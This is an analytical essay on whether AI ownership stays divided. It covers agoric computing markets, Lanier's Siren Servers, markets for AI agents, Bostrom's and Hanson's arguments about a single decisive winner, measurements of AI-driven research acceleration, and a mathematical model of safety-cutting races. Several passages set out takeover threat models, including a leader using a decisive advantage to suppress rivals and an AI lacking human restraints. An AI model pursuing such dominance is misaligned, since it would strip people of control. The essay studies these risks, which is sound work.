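The urgent job runs first, but the student still gets a turn. For each slice, the bank also does best to bid what the slice is worth to it. If it bid 3 in the third round, it would lose a slice worth 5 that it could have had for 4. If it bid 7 in the fourth, it would win but pay 6 for a slice worth 5. If the winner instead paid its own bid, bidders would have to guess what the others would offer, which Drexler and Miller regarded as wasted effort.

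The hospital, the bank and the student have no common purpose, and none needs to know what the others are doing. Miller and Drexler thought a large market of this kind could be very intelligent, meaning it could achieve many different goals set by its users, even though "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". Unlike the global brain forecasts, this view has traders coexisting peacefully under only the rules of trade.

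But the auction only determines who gets the processor. The bank could use its slices to break into the hospital's records for the same price. The order of service also depends on both money and urgency, so a hospital with a budget of 4 would have waited behind the bank.

The owner of the processor collects 16 over the four slices. If the owner also runs the auction and can see the bids, it can enter a false bid of 4 in the second round, and the bank will pay 4 instead of 2. The protection between programs has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the machine they run on can ignore it. Miller and Drexler suggested sealed boxes that would erase their memory if anybody tried to open them.

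Miller and Drexler offered some reasons why full agoric systems had not appeared by 1988: programmers could still manage large systems without markets, small systems did not justify the bookkeeping, and the big research networks were not run for profit. Part of the idea has since become ordinary business. Companies rent processing and storage from one another by the hour or less, and in 2009 Amazon began to auction spare capacity on its own machines, under rules it wrote and with all bids submitted to it.

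### Lanier's fiefdoms and Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier worried mainly about the people who own computers. Many of his colleagues expected computers to become intelligent enough to take over from people within decades. Lanier replied that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened, and that treating technology as autonomous excused them.

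Lanier wrote in the essay that biologists were not building one giant electronic brain but a mess of "data and modeling fiefdoms". He blamed bad software for this, although the word "fiefdoms" suggests feudal lords guarding their land. Each laboratory's programs required data in their own format, so tired researchers had to transfer it between programs by hand.

He gave two reasons to fear a widening gap between the richest and everyone else. First, computers make business faster. People could now make in months a fortune that used to take decades, and since they lived at least as long as before, they had time to get much richer. Second, the rich might buy longer lives or genetic improvements for their children, until they were almost a separate species.

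The second reason depends on software staying bad. Lanier thought near-immortality would be cheap if software improved a lot and expensive if it didn't, and he expected it not to. Processors were getting faster, but programs were getting slower and more bloated, and the smallest mistake could break them. Doubling the size of a problem also often far more than doubles the time it takes to solve. He found some comfort in bad software, since it would make terrible biological weapons expensive too.

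The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, replied the following year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He pointed out that speech recognition software had cost $5,000 in 1985, recognised 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 package recognised 100,000 words after five minutes of training. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year.

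The six-year figure is roughly consistent with his own experience. He wrote that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If that means four people for three months instead of twelve people for twelve months, the work fell from 144 person-months to 12, which is a doubling of productivity about every seven years. But this is one manager's recollection, so it is weak evidence about programming in general.

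Lanier had also questioned whether such trends continue. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he imagined dinosaurs that charted their own growth and concluded that their descendants would touch the moon. Kurzweil replied that each technology does level off, but another then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, one region at a time, and to have the software for human-level intelligence by around 2030.

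He discussed the rich and the poor only briefly. He argued that new technologies soon become almost free, and gave the information on the web as an example.

### What is left of Lanier's case

The premise about software has proved wrong. AI systems now write, test and repair large programs, and they can usually work out what a misspelt or vague request means. Lanier's claim that AI as a whole rested on an intellectual mistake has also proved wrong, as has his half-joking forecast of a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everybody would have a job looking after computers.

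Kurzweil was right that systems that learn would be less brittle than systems programmed rule by rule, but he was mostly wrong about how engineers would build them. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text and pictures that people had made, rather than rebuilding the brain region by region. This use of people's work gave Lanier new material for his argument about owners.

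By 2024, an owner's decision had replaced bad software as the thing keeping researchers in biology apart. In 2022 the AI company Google DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins in a single free database, so in this field good software did what Lanier had thought was a distant prospect. But when the company announced the next version of its program in 2024, it offered outsiders only a limited web service and barred commercial use, while a sister company was already using the program to look for drugs.

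Kurzweil's point about prices is correct but incomplete. Suppose the price of a unit of computing falls from $1,000 to $1. A school with $1,000 to spend can now buy 1,000 units instead of one, which may transform its teaching. A company with $1 billion can buy a billion units instead of a million. Both can buy a thousand times as much as before, but the company can still buy a million times as much as the school. Cheaper computing helps with anything that depends on how much you have, but not with contests that depend on having more than somebody else, such as being first to spot a change in the price of wheat.

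Lanier's first reason for fearing a gulf still holds, and better software probably strengthens it, because the owner of a more capable machine can do more with it. His second reason is much weaker, since by his own account good software should make medical advances cheap. He also took comfort in his premise, which has failed. If software no longer makes dangerous biology difficult, the weapons he hoped would stay expensive may become cheaper.

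His conclusion that people would remain in control is harder to defend. He listed three futures for tiny robots: they would run old software, evolve as slowly as nature, or do new things but depend on people. He could leave out a fourth, in which they do new things without depending on people, only because he thought nobody could write the software.

A later opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, by the media scholar Joseph Jones, argues that companies use AI to find people's weaknesses and keep them on a website longer. This harm comes from AI that works well, and it grows as the software improves. Jones has good examples of owners working against their users, but they don't support his title's claim that AI doesn't threaten humanity, because a machine could serve its owner badly and still be dangerous to everyone.

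### How a Siren Server works

Lanier's argument in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* no longer depended on software being bad. The book introduced the term "Siren Server" for a powerful computer, or a group of them, whose owner gains from knowing far more than the people who use it. The name comes from the singers in Homer who lured sailors onto the rocks. The historian George Dyson applied the term to Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google in his introduction to an excerpt from the book, *Share the Digital Wealth* (Dyson and Lanier). Lanier also included insurers, financial firms and intelligence agencies.

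In his account, the server collects data from everybody on the network, usually without paying for it. Its owner analyses the data with better computers and staff than anyone else has, keeps the results secret, and uses them to choose which risks to accept. Somebody else has to bear the risks the owner refuses.

Lanier's example is a health insurer that uses data to accept only people who are cheap to insure. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 90 need treatment costing $1,000 a year and 10 need treatment costing $20,000, for a total of $290,000. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would break even by charging each person $2,900.

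Now an insurer with better data accepts only the healthy 90 and charges them $1,500 each. It receives $135,000, spends $90,000 on their treatment and keeps $45,000. The sick still need treatment costing $200,000. If all 100 people share that cost equally through taxes, each pays another $2,000. The healthy then pay $3,500 in total instead of $2,900, even though their premiums are lower. Nobody is healthier, and the public is $45,000 worse off, which is the amount of the insurer's profit.

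Sorting people by risk is sometimes useful. A car insurer that charges reckless drivers more may persuade some of them to slow down. Governments can also forbid sorting, as the United States has done since 2014 for existing illnesses in most health insurance. Lanier's mechanism is strongest where the data reveals a risk that people can't change and the law allows the computer's owner to refuse to take it on.

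The same shift can happen without any refusal. Merion West, an online magazine, gives the example of ride-sharing companies, which leave their drivers with the risk of an unsteady income. On a quiet night, a company that only matches drivers with passengers loses much less money than a taxi firm that pays wages.

### When several servers compete

Lanier thought rivalry between servers could harm everyone else rather than protect them. He accepted that a single server that profits from an odd movement in prices might be doing a service, since its trades tend to correct the movement. But when many servers try to profit from the same movement, he argued, they start to react to one another, and together they take money from everyone else to no purpose.

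Suppose a trading program detects that people are complaining online about mosquitoes, and buys shares in a company that makes insect repellent. The price rises from $10 to $12, which is about right given the extra sales to come. If nine more programs also track the complaints, the price will reach $12 sooner and each program will make less profit, which is the usual argument for competition. If the nine track the share price instead, they may treat each other's purchases as signs that the shares are worth more and push the price to $20. People who buy at $18 then lose money when it falls back. Lanier's claim fits the second case, but he gives no measure of how common it is.

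Lanier argued more generally that a server's advantage lasts only while its rivals lack the same information, so each owner has a reason to collect more and reveal less. Owners also try to get above one another by collecting data about those who collect data. A company may lose this contest and vanish, but Lanier thought another of the same kind would take its place. If he is right, users gain little when one owner defeats another.

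Once a server is big enough, people join because everyone else is there and stay because leaving is hard. Its owner can then start to rearrange the market around it. Lanier compared such an owner to a communist central planner, equally prone to stupid decisions. Miller and Drexler had proposed computer markets to get away from central planning, but on Lanier's account private companies became the new central planners.

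He also thought the arrangement would undermine itself. In an article for Communications of the ACM, he imagined a future in which the owners of large computing centres prosper and everyone else gets free services and advertising. But advertising only pays if people have money to spend. As more things become free, fewer people can earn a living by making them, and he expected this to lead to a violent swing towards socialism.

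### Paying people for their data

Lanier's remedy was to pay people a small royalty whenever somebody uses information that came from them. Everything a person makes or does online would keep a permanent link to that person. The idea came from Ted Nelson, who in the 1960s designed a network that would hold only one logical copy of each file and charge a tiny fee to read it. The agoric design also included royalties, but they went to people who wrote programs. Lanier wanted to include people whose clicks and sentences make the programs work. He later gave the example of translators, whose work trains translation software and adds to the fortunes of "whoever runs the computers".

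Lanier rejected the objection that most people have nothing valuable to sell. He argued that investors already pay billions for companies whose main asset is information about ordinary people. For example, the photo-sharing service Instagram had thirteen employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for a billion dollars in 2012, and Lanier attributed its value to its millions of users.

Instagram's sale price shows that its users were valuable together, but not that each would have earned much. It had about 30 million users at the time, so dividing the whole price among them would have given each a single payment of roughly $33. Lanier expected such payments to grow as machines took over more work and information became a larger part of the economy. They might, but people would then also depend on them much more.

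People who sell their data also have little bargaining power. Suppose a company needs 10,000 photographs of bridges to train a program, and a million people have one to sell. The set may be worth a great deal to the company, but the company can easily replace any one seller, so the price of each photograph will fall towards nothing. Sellers could do better by joining together. Lanier respected unions and similar protections for middle incomes, but thought they attracted corruption.

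Bookkeeping is another difficulty, and Miller and Drexler's warning about very small transactions applies here. A language model trains on so much text that nobody can easily measure how much one person's sentences contributed to one answer. A system that tried to measure this would need to track what everyone reads, writes and uses. Whoever kept those records would know more about people than any existing company does, and so would own the largest Siren Server.

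The title of Lucas's *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, a critical review of Lanier's book, compares Nelson's network, Xanadu, to the ideal communities that the French socialist Charles Fourier planned in the early nineteenth century. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because Lanier explains how people would live under his system better than he explains why the present owners would agree to it.

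### Markets for AI agents

In the agoric papers the traders were mostly simple programs. The early paper *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* extended the approach to mobile agents, which are programs that move from one machine to another. The machines they visit earn money, which goes to users to spend on sending out more programs. Today's AI agents, which take actions over many steps on someone's behalf, can do much more, such as searching for a supplier, negotiating and paying.

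In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered what will happen when very large numbers of AI agents trade. They sorted agent markets by whether somebody had designed them and how easily their effects spread into the human economy. They thought the world was heading for a market that nobody had designed and that was wide open to the rest of the economy. Such a market could coordinate people's activities on a scale never seen before. But a crash among agents could reach people's savings before anyone could step in, and people with better agents could get better deals and become richer still.

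They therefore want people to design these markets deliberately, before habits and interests make them hard to change. To help the hospital that was too poor to outbid the bank, they follow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency. If two patients want the same nine o'clock appointment, the one who bids more has less left for other things, so the bids reflect what each patient wants rather than how rich they are. They also discuss "mission economies", markets whose rewards direct agents towards a goal that society has chosen. These would have a limited common purpose, which Miller and Drexler had been content to leave out of their system.

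Other proposals would make agents accountable for their actions. Agents would carry verifiable credentials, and people would supervise the markets and settle disputes. Barriers between the agents' market and the human economy could keep a crash from spreading, though they would also block some useful trade.

These are still only designs. Equal budgets would not give people equal agents, and experiments in which AI agents trade with each other have begun to measure how much a stronger agent gains. The harder problem is getting owners to take part. A company that can outbid everyone in dollars has little reason to move its business to a market where it has the same allowance as a student. It will keep trading in dollars unless a government requires it to move or the new market offers something it can't get elsewhere.

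## Whether one owner would overtake the rest, from 1998

Rules for a market of AI agents matter only while several owners need one another's business. An owner far enough ahead of the rest could ignore the rules or write new ones. In the 1990s, people who expected superhuman machines began to argue about whether ownership would stay divided.

### The exchange about Vinge

In 1993 the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the Singularity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited other writers, including Heylighen, Kelly, Drexler and Miller, to criticise the idea, and Vinge replied to them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

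The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it highly questionable that a dominant AI would arise, meaning one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being in control. Great intelligence doesn't always come with a desire to rule or a talent for it. Richard Feynman, for example, was one of the best physicists of his century but never ran for president. A superintelligent machine might also want things that people don't compete for, much as bacteria do. Vinge liked this comparison and agreed that nobody dominates bacteria.

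Nielsen's examples are weaker when machines have owners, because a machine with no ambition can still serve an ambitious government. Rival AI companies also compete for the same chips and customers, whereas people and bacteria live in separate niches.

Other critics thought a leader would still need everyone else. The philosopher Max More argued that a lone superintelligence would have to raise money, win cooperation and wait for the results of experiments, so it could not move much faster than the rest of the world. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford added that a small group that pulled ahead would have to protect its supplies from the angry people it left behind. Vinge answered that such a group would soon have its own infrastructure. Much depends on whether the leader could replace other people's factories before its need for them slowed it down.

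Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, compared how fast technology grows with how fast it spreads. Technology helps people develop more technology, so a rich group can afford more scientists and grow richer still. Technology also spreads between groups through journals, trade and imitation. If it grows faster than it spreads, the differences between groups grow exponentially, and one small group might come to dominate completely. Sandberg didn't claim to know which was faster.

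Vinge feared an arms race. He imagined two states, each with a military programme to build a superhuman mind and each convinced that whoever finished first would win permanently. As their spying improved, the race would come down to a few final hours in which both took very big risks, and he thought this might cause human extinction. The danger in this scenario comes from the states' belief that finishing first would be decisive, which could be wrong.

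### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Bostrom, who also took part in 1998, said he suspected there might not be several independent competitors after the Singularity. He developed this suspicion into an argument over the next sixteen years, most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). There he used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument has three premises.

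One premise is that machines will improve themselves quickly once they become good at AI research. In the book, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose a laboratory's staff contribute 100 units of effort to each new version of an AI. The AI contributes 100 at first and twice as much with each version, so the total effort rises from 200 to 300 to 500. If each version is a tenth harder to improve than the last, the speed rises from 200 to 273 to 413. If each version is twice as hard to improve as the last, the speed falls from 200 to 150 to 125, so self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up.

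Another premise is that the leader's head start will be longer than the takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the runner-up is four months behind and follows the same path. If the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes three months before the runner-up starts. If it lasts two years, the runner-up is five-sixths of the way through when the leader finishes. In past races for important technologies, Bostrom found gaps of a few months to a few years. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. He concluded that a takeoff of hours or days would probably produce one winner, that a takeoff of decades would probably produce several, and that anything in between could produce either result.

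The remaining premise is that the leader will use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom replied that people have moral limits, fear losing what they have, and must persuade colleagues who may disobey, whereas an AI might have none of these restraints. The leader also may not need to conquer anyone. Bostrom had already pointed out in his paper on singletons that a leader could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in fields its security depends on.

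The argument works only if all three premises are true. If each had an independent 60% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 22%. Bostrom could still think a singleton more likely than not because he saw other ways for one to form. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, and the trend may continue. A terrible war might also persuade governments to accept a common authority, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He expected better surveillance to help a central power and better cryptography to help people resist one.

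### Hanson's replies

In 2008 Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had also joined the 1998 exchange. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might overtake the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that people have improved their tools for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign their own brains, while an AI that could rewrite its own code would keep getting better at improving itself.

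Hanson agreed that machines as able as people would transform the economy, and he expected it to double within weeks or months. But he expected many owners to share in this growth. He thought intelligence consists mostly of many small skills and pieces of knowledge, which no single team could collect faster than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how minds work, which one team might find and keep to itself.

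One of Hanson's main reasons for doubting that one owner would overtake the rest was that technology spreads. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal from it, but other countries copied its machines and hired its mechanics, and within a century some had overtaken it. Ideas about AI can leak faster, because researchers take them along when they change jobs.

His argument also relied on specialisation. Almost every company buys most of what it uses from others, and he expected AI developers to buy data, software and equipment in the same way. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart deliberately built tools to help his team build better tools. His inventions changed computing, but other organisations developed them and made most of the money.

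Trade can benefit a leader even if it is better at everything. Suppose a leader's machines can design ten vaccines or ten bridges in a month, and a follower's can design two vaccines or four bridges. The leader gives up one vaccine design for each bridge it designs, while the follower gives up only half of one. If the follower trades each bridge design for three-quarters of a vaccine design, both gain, and the leader has a reason to keep the follower in business.

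This example compares trade only with not trading. A leader that could seize the follower's computers and run its own programs on them might get ten bridge designs a month without paying for any. Trade is better for the leader only if seizing the computers is expensive or the leader thinks it wrong. Hanson's case against a single winner therefore holds only if the follower can defend itself, which depends on how large a lead can get.

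Developments since 2008 support each side on different points. The strongest AI came from large companies that spent billions of dollars and used text written by millions of people, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team with a secret insight. But one general method produced systems that can write programs, translate and prove theorems, whereas Hanson had expected progress to depend more on separate tools for separate jobs.

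### The arithmetic of a lead

METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

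If two owners' machines both double in power every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's machines 2 to the power of *L*/*D* times as powerful as the other's. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.85 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 |

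At METR's rate, an owner seven months behind would have machines that can do seven-hour tasks when the leader's can do 27-hour tasks. If task length doubled every month instead, the same delay would limit the follower's machines to tasks of under 13 minutes. A lead that is harmless when progress is slow could therefore become enormous if progress sped up.

These ratios are based on both owners improving at the same rate. If they start level, and the leader's machines double in power every three months and the follower's every four, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 after one year and a factor of 4 after two. The follower would need four months at its own rate to make up the first gap and eight to make up the second.

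An owner whose machines can complete tasks several times longer than a rival's isn't necessarily that many times more powerful. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, and none in the original set required a model to deal with other agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasizes this limitation, which is serious when judging who would win a conflict. A follower can also divide a 27-hour job into shorter ones, or run four times as many machines. Even a large lead may not make an attack safe. A country with 385 nuclear missiles can't safely attack a country with 100, because it has no defence against the few that would survive. In other contests a tiny lead is enough. If two owners' machines look for the same flaw in a bank's software, the one that finds it an hour earlier may get everything.

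The measurements are also rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, so the uncertainty about this one model was larger than the effect of a seven-month lead at METR's rate.

### How far apart the owners are

The leading American companies were close together in November 2026. Google's best model scored 1,527 points in Arena's ranking by users' votes, against 1,511 for Meta's and 1,506 for Anthropic's, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The best Chinese model scored 1,488. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point lead means users would prefer Google's model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time. The order also changes with the task. Anthropic led the separate ranking for building web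 pages, with Google second among the companies and OpenAI just behind it.

Test results showed a similar pattern among the leaders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index at its most expensive setting, but that the leaders tied at 62 points if it ran one setting lower.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is a good test of diffusion. A developer keeps a closed model on its own computers, while anybody can download and run an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If these delays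 also held for task length, then at METR's doubling time the leading closed models could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as Kimi could and 3.1 times as long as Ergo could.

Other measures disagree about the size of the gap and whether it is growing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months and found that open models were improving faster. Mozilla estimated a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, rates at which open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* soon reported an estimate that the gap could instead grow to nine months. The reasons were that American rules were cutting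 off Chinese companies' access to chips and American companies were making it harder to train new models on their models' answers.

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for the whole history, because each test suits a particular period. The followers look close on an old test once everyone scores near the maximum, and they can look further behind on a new test than they are at ordinary work.

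These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier in private. By October Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A decisive lead would probably begin with such private models, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart the best of them are.

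### Whether AI already speeds up its own development

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much its models were helping to build their successors. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it.

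Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. The secrecy is evidence about diffusion, since a company that expected rivals to learn its methods anyway would have less reason to hide them.

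Anthropic's staff thought AI was helping them far more than the overall result suggests. Users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, but both figures could be right if AI helps with only part of the work. If AI makes half of a ten-day project 12 times faster, the project still takes about five and a half days, so the team works less than twice as fast.

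OpenAI's own figures show the same unevenness. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that forecasts based on METR's tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The contrast is large, since AI has a 50% success rate on METR's tasks at up to 27 hours but only 46% on OpenAI's research tasks at two to four hours. Still, a doubling in seven months is fast, and the sceptics' data are stronger evidence that full automation hasn't arrived than that it is far away.

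Whether one company is speeding up alone matters more to the question of a single winner. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times based on test scores for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times based on all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That could mean Anthropic is pulling away. METR also offered two less dramatic explanations. The tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

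A speed-up that reaches everybody in turn widens the leader's lead in steps but not in time. Suppose two companies advance by one step a month, with the follower four steps behind, and each doubles its speed when it reaches a certain level. The leader reaches it first and takes eight steps in the next four months, while the follower takes four and arrives at the same level. From then on the follower is eight steps behind, but at its new speed it still needs only four months to cover them. Whether the leader can do something decisive in those four months depends on how much of an advantage eight steps give it.

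### Spreading AI as widely as possible

Owners and governments can also try to decide the outcome. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to prevent a few owners from controlling AI. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that nobody would have much more of it than others. They expected the well-meaning majority to use their AI to hold back the occasional criminal who misused it.

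Two years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined this idea and found that it depends on what developers share. He thought it clearly useful to publish safety methods and disclose goals. Publishing code and scientific results would make it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits of AI to itself. But it would also narrow the gap between competitors just before the most dangerous systems appear, when a developer that stops to make its system safe might lose the race.

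He also asked why a company would invest in research that everybody could copy. One reason is that copying takes time and effort, so the inventor has no competitors for a while, even without a patent. Another is that the best young researchers want to publish to become known, so companies that want to hire them have to allow it. In 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Anthropic's deletions from METR's report suggest that these motives have become much weaker now that the commercial stakes are higher. OpenAI also stopped releasing its strongest models for download.

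Even when a model is free, not everyone can run it. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single such chip scored 23 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used. Open weights therefore spread power among companies, universities and governments with large computers much more than among ordinary people, and whoever owns the chips keeps much of the control.

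### A lead for the democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is named after Brautigan's poem about computers that look after everyone. It proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and limit its adversaries' access to chips and equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, and would do better to stop competing and accept the offer.

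The plan combines a threat with a promise, the mixture that worked best in the crises Keohane described. But the members would have to trust each other with an unusually powerful weapon, though their companies compete. A country that expects to be at the coalition's mercy may act before the lead becomes decisive. Amodei also runs one of the companies that would do the building, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

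It isn't clear how far ahead the coalition would need to be. Amodei argued in 2026 that the democracies could slow down their AI development to make it safer, but by no more than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She concluded that the obstacle was mostly psychological, because Americans still described China as about to win even though it had been behind in test after test. If she is right, a larger lead may not make the leader feel any safer, and the temporary advantage Amodei had in mind could become a permanent aim.

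### The case for many centres of power

Others don't want anyone to win. The novelist and physicist David Brin argued in the 1998 exchange that science, democracy and markets all work because people can hold each other to account, which is difficult if one party is far stronger than the rest. Bostrom, who favours a good singleton, accepts part of this. When one country in a divided world adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to places where life is better. Under a singleton, none of these remedies exists, and its mistakes might last forever.

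When many owners hold power, each is a possible source of disaster. Suppose every owner of very powerful AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk is 1% with one owner, nearly 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. But if the owners can stop 95% of each other's catastrophes, the risk with a hundred owners falls to about 5%. So the case for dispersed power is strongest where defence is easier than attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He urged people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone control over others, such as secure software and better defences against epidemics.

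*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, describes eight scenarios for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains power from it. Centralised development can strengthen the United States and its allies or their adversaries, and the results of dispersed development also vary.

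The amount of central control and the quality of the outcome can vary separately, because the outcome depends on what the owners want and what they can prevent, and the number of owners determines neither. A coalition that controls all the strongest machines could give its medicines to everybody or keep other countries poor. A hundred independent owners could check one another's worst plans, or one of them could release a disease that the others can't stop.

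## Races between owners and the case for restraint, from 2013

An owner who means no harm can still cause a disaster by hurrying. Testing a new AI thoroughly takes time, and a company or state that expects its rivals to skip the tests may skip them too. In 1998, Vinge sketched a race like this between two states. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the idea into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which later writers have extended and disputed.

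### A race that the least careful can win

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

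A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that the weaker ones can't catch up by giving up safety.

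In a race between two teams, with *e* and *µ* both equal to 1 and neither team knowing its own capability or its rival's, each has a 50% chance of success if both choose total safety. If team A then lowers its safety to 0.9, it finishes first 59.5% of the time, and 90% of those wins turn out well. Its chance of success rises to about 53.6%, while team B's falls to 40.5%. B has the same reason to cut its own safety, and then A has a reason to cut again.

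The cuts stop when a further one would cost as much as it gains. A tiny cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in races that the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in *n*, so this cost is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

and this is the Nash equilibrium as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

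For the two teams, *s* is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team now has a 25% chance of success, half its chance when both were careful. A team that lowered its *s* to 0.4 would win more races, but its chance of success would fall to 23.8%, so neither goes lower. As in the prisoner's dilemma, sensible choices leave both teams worse off.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

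| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

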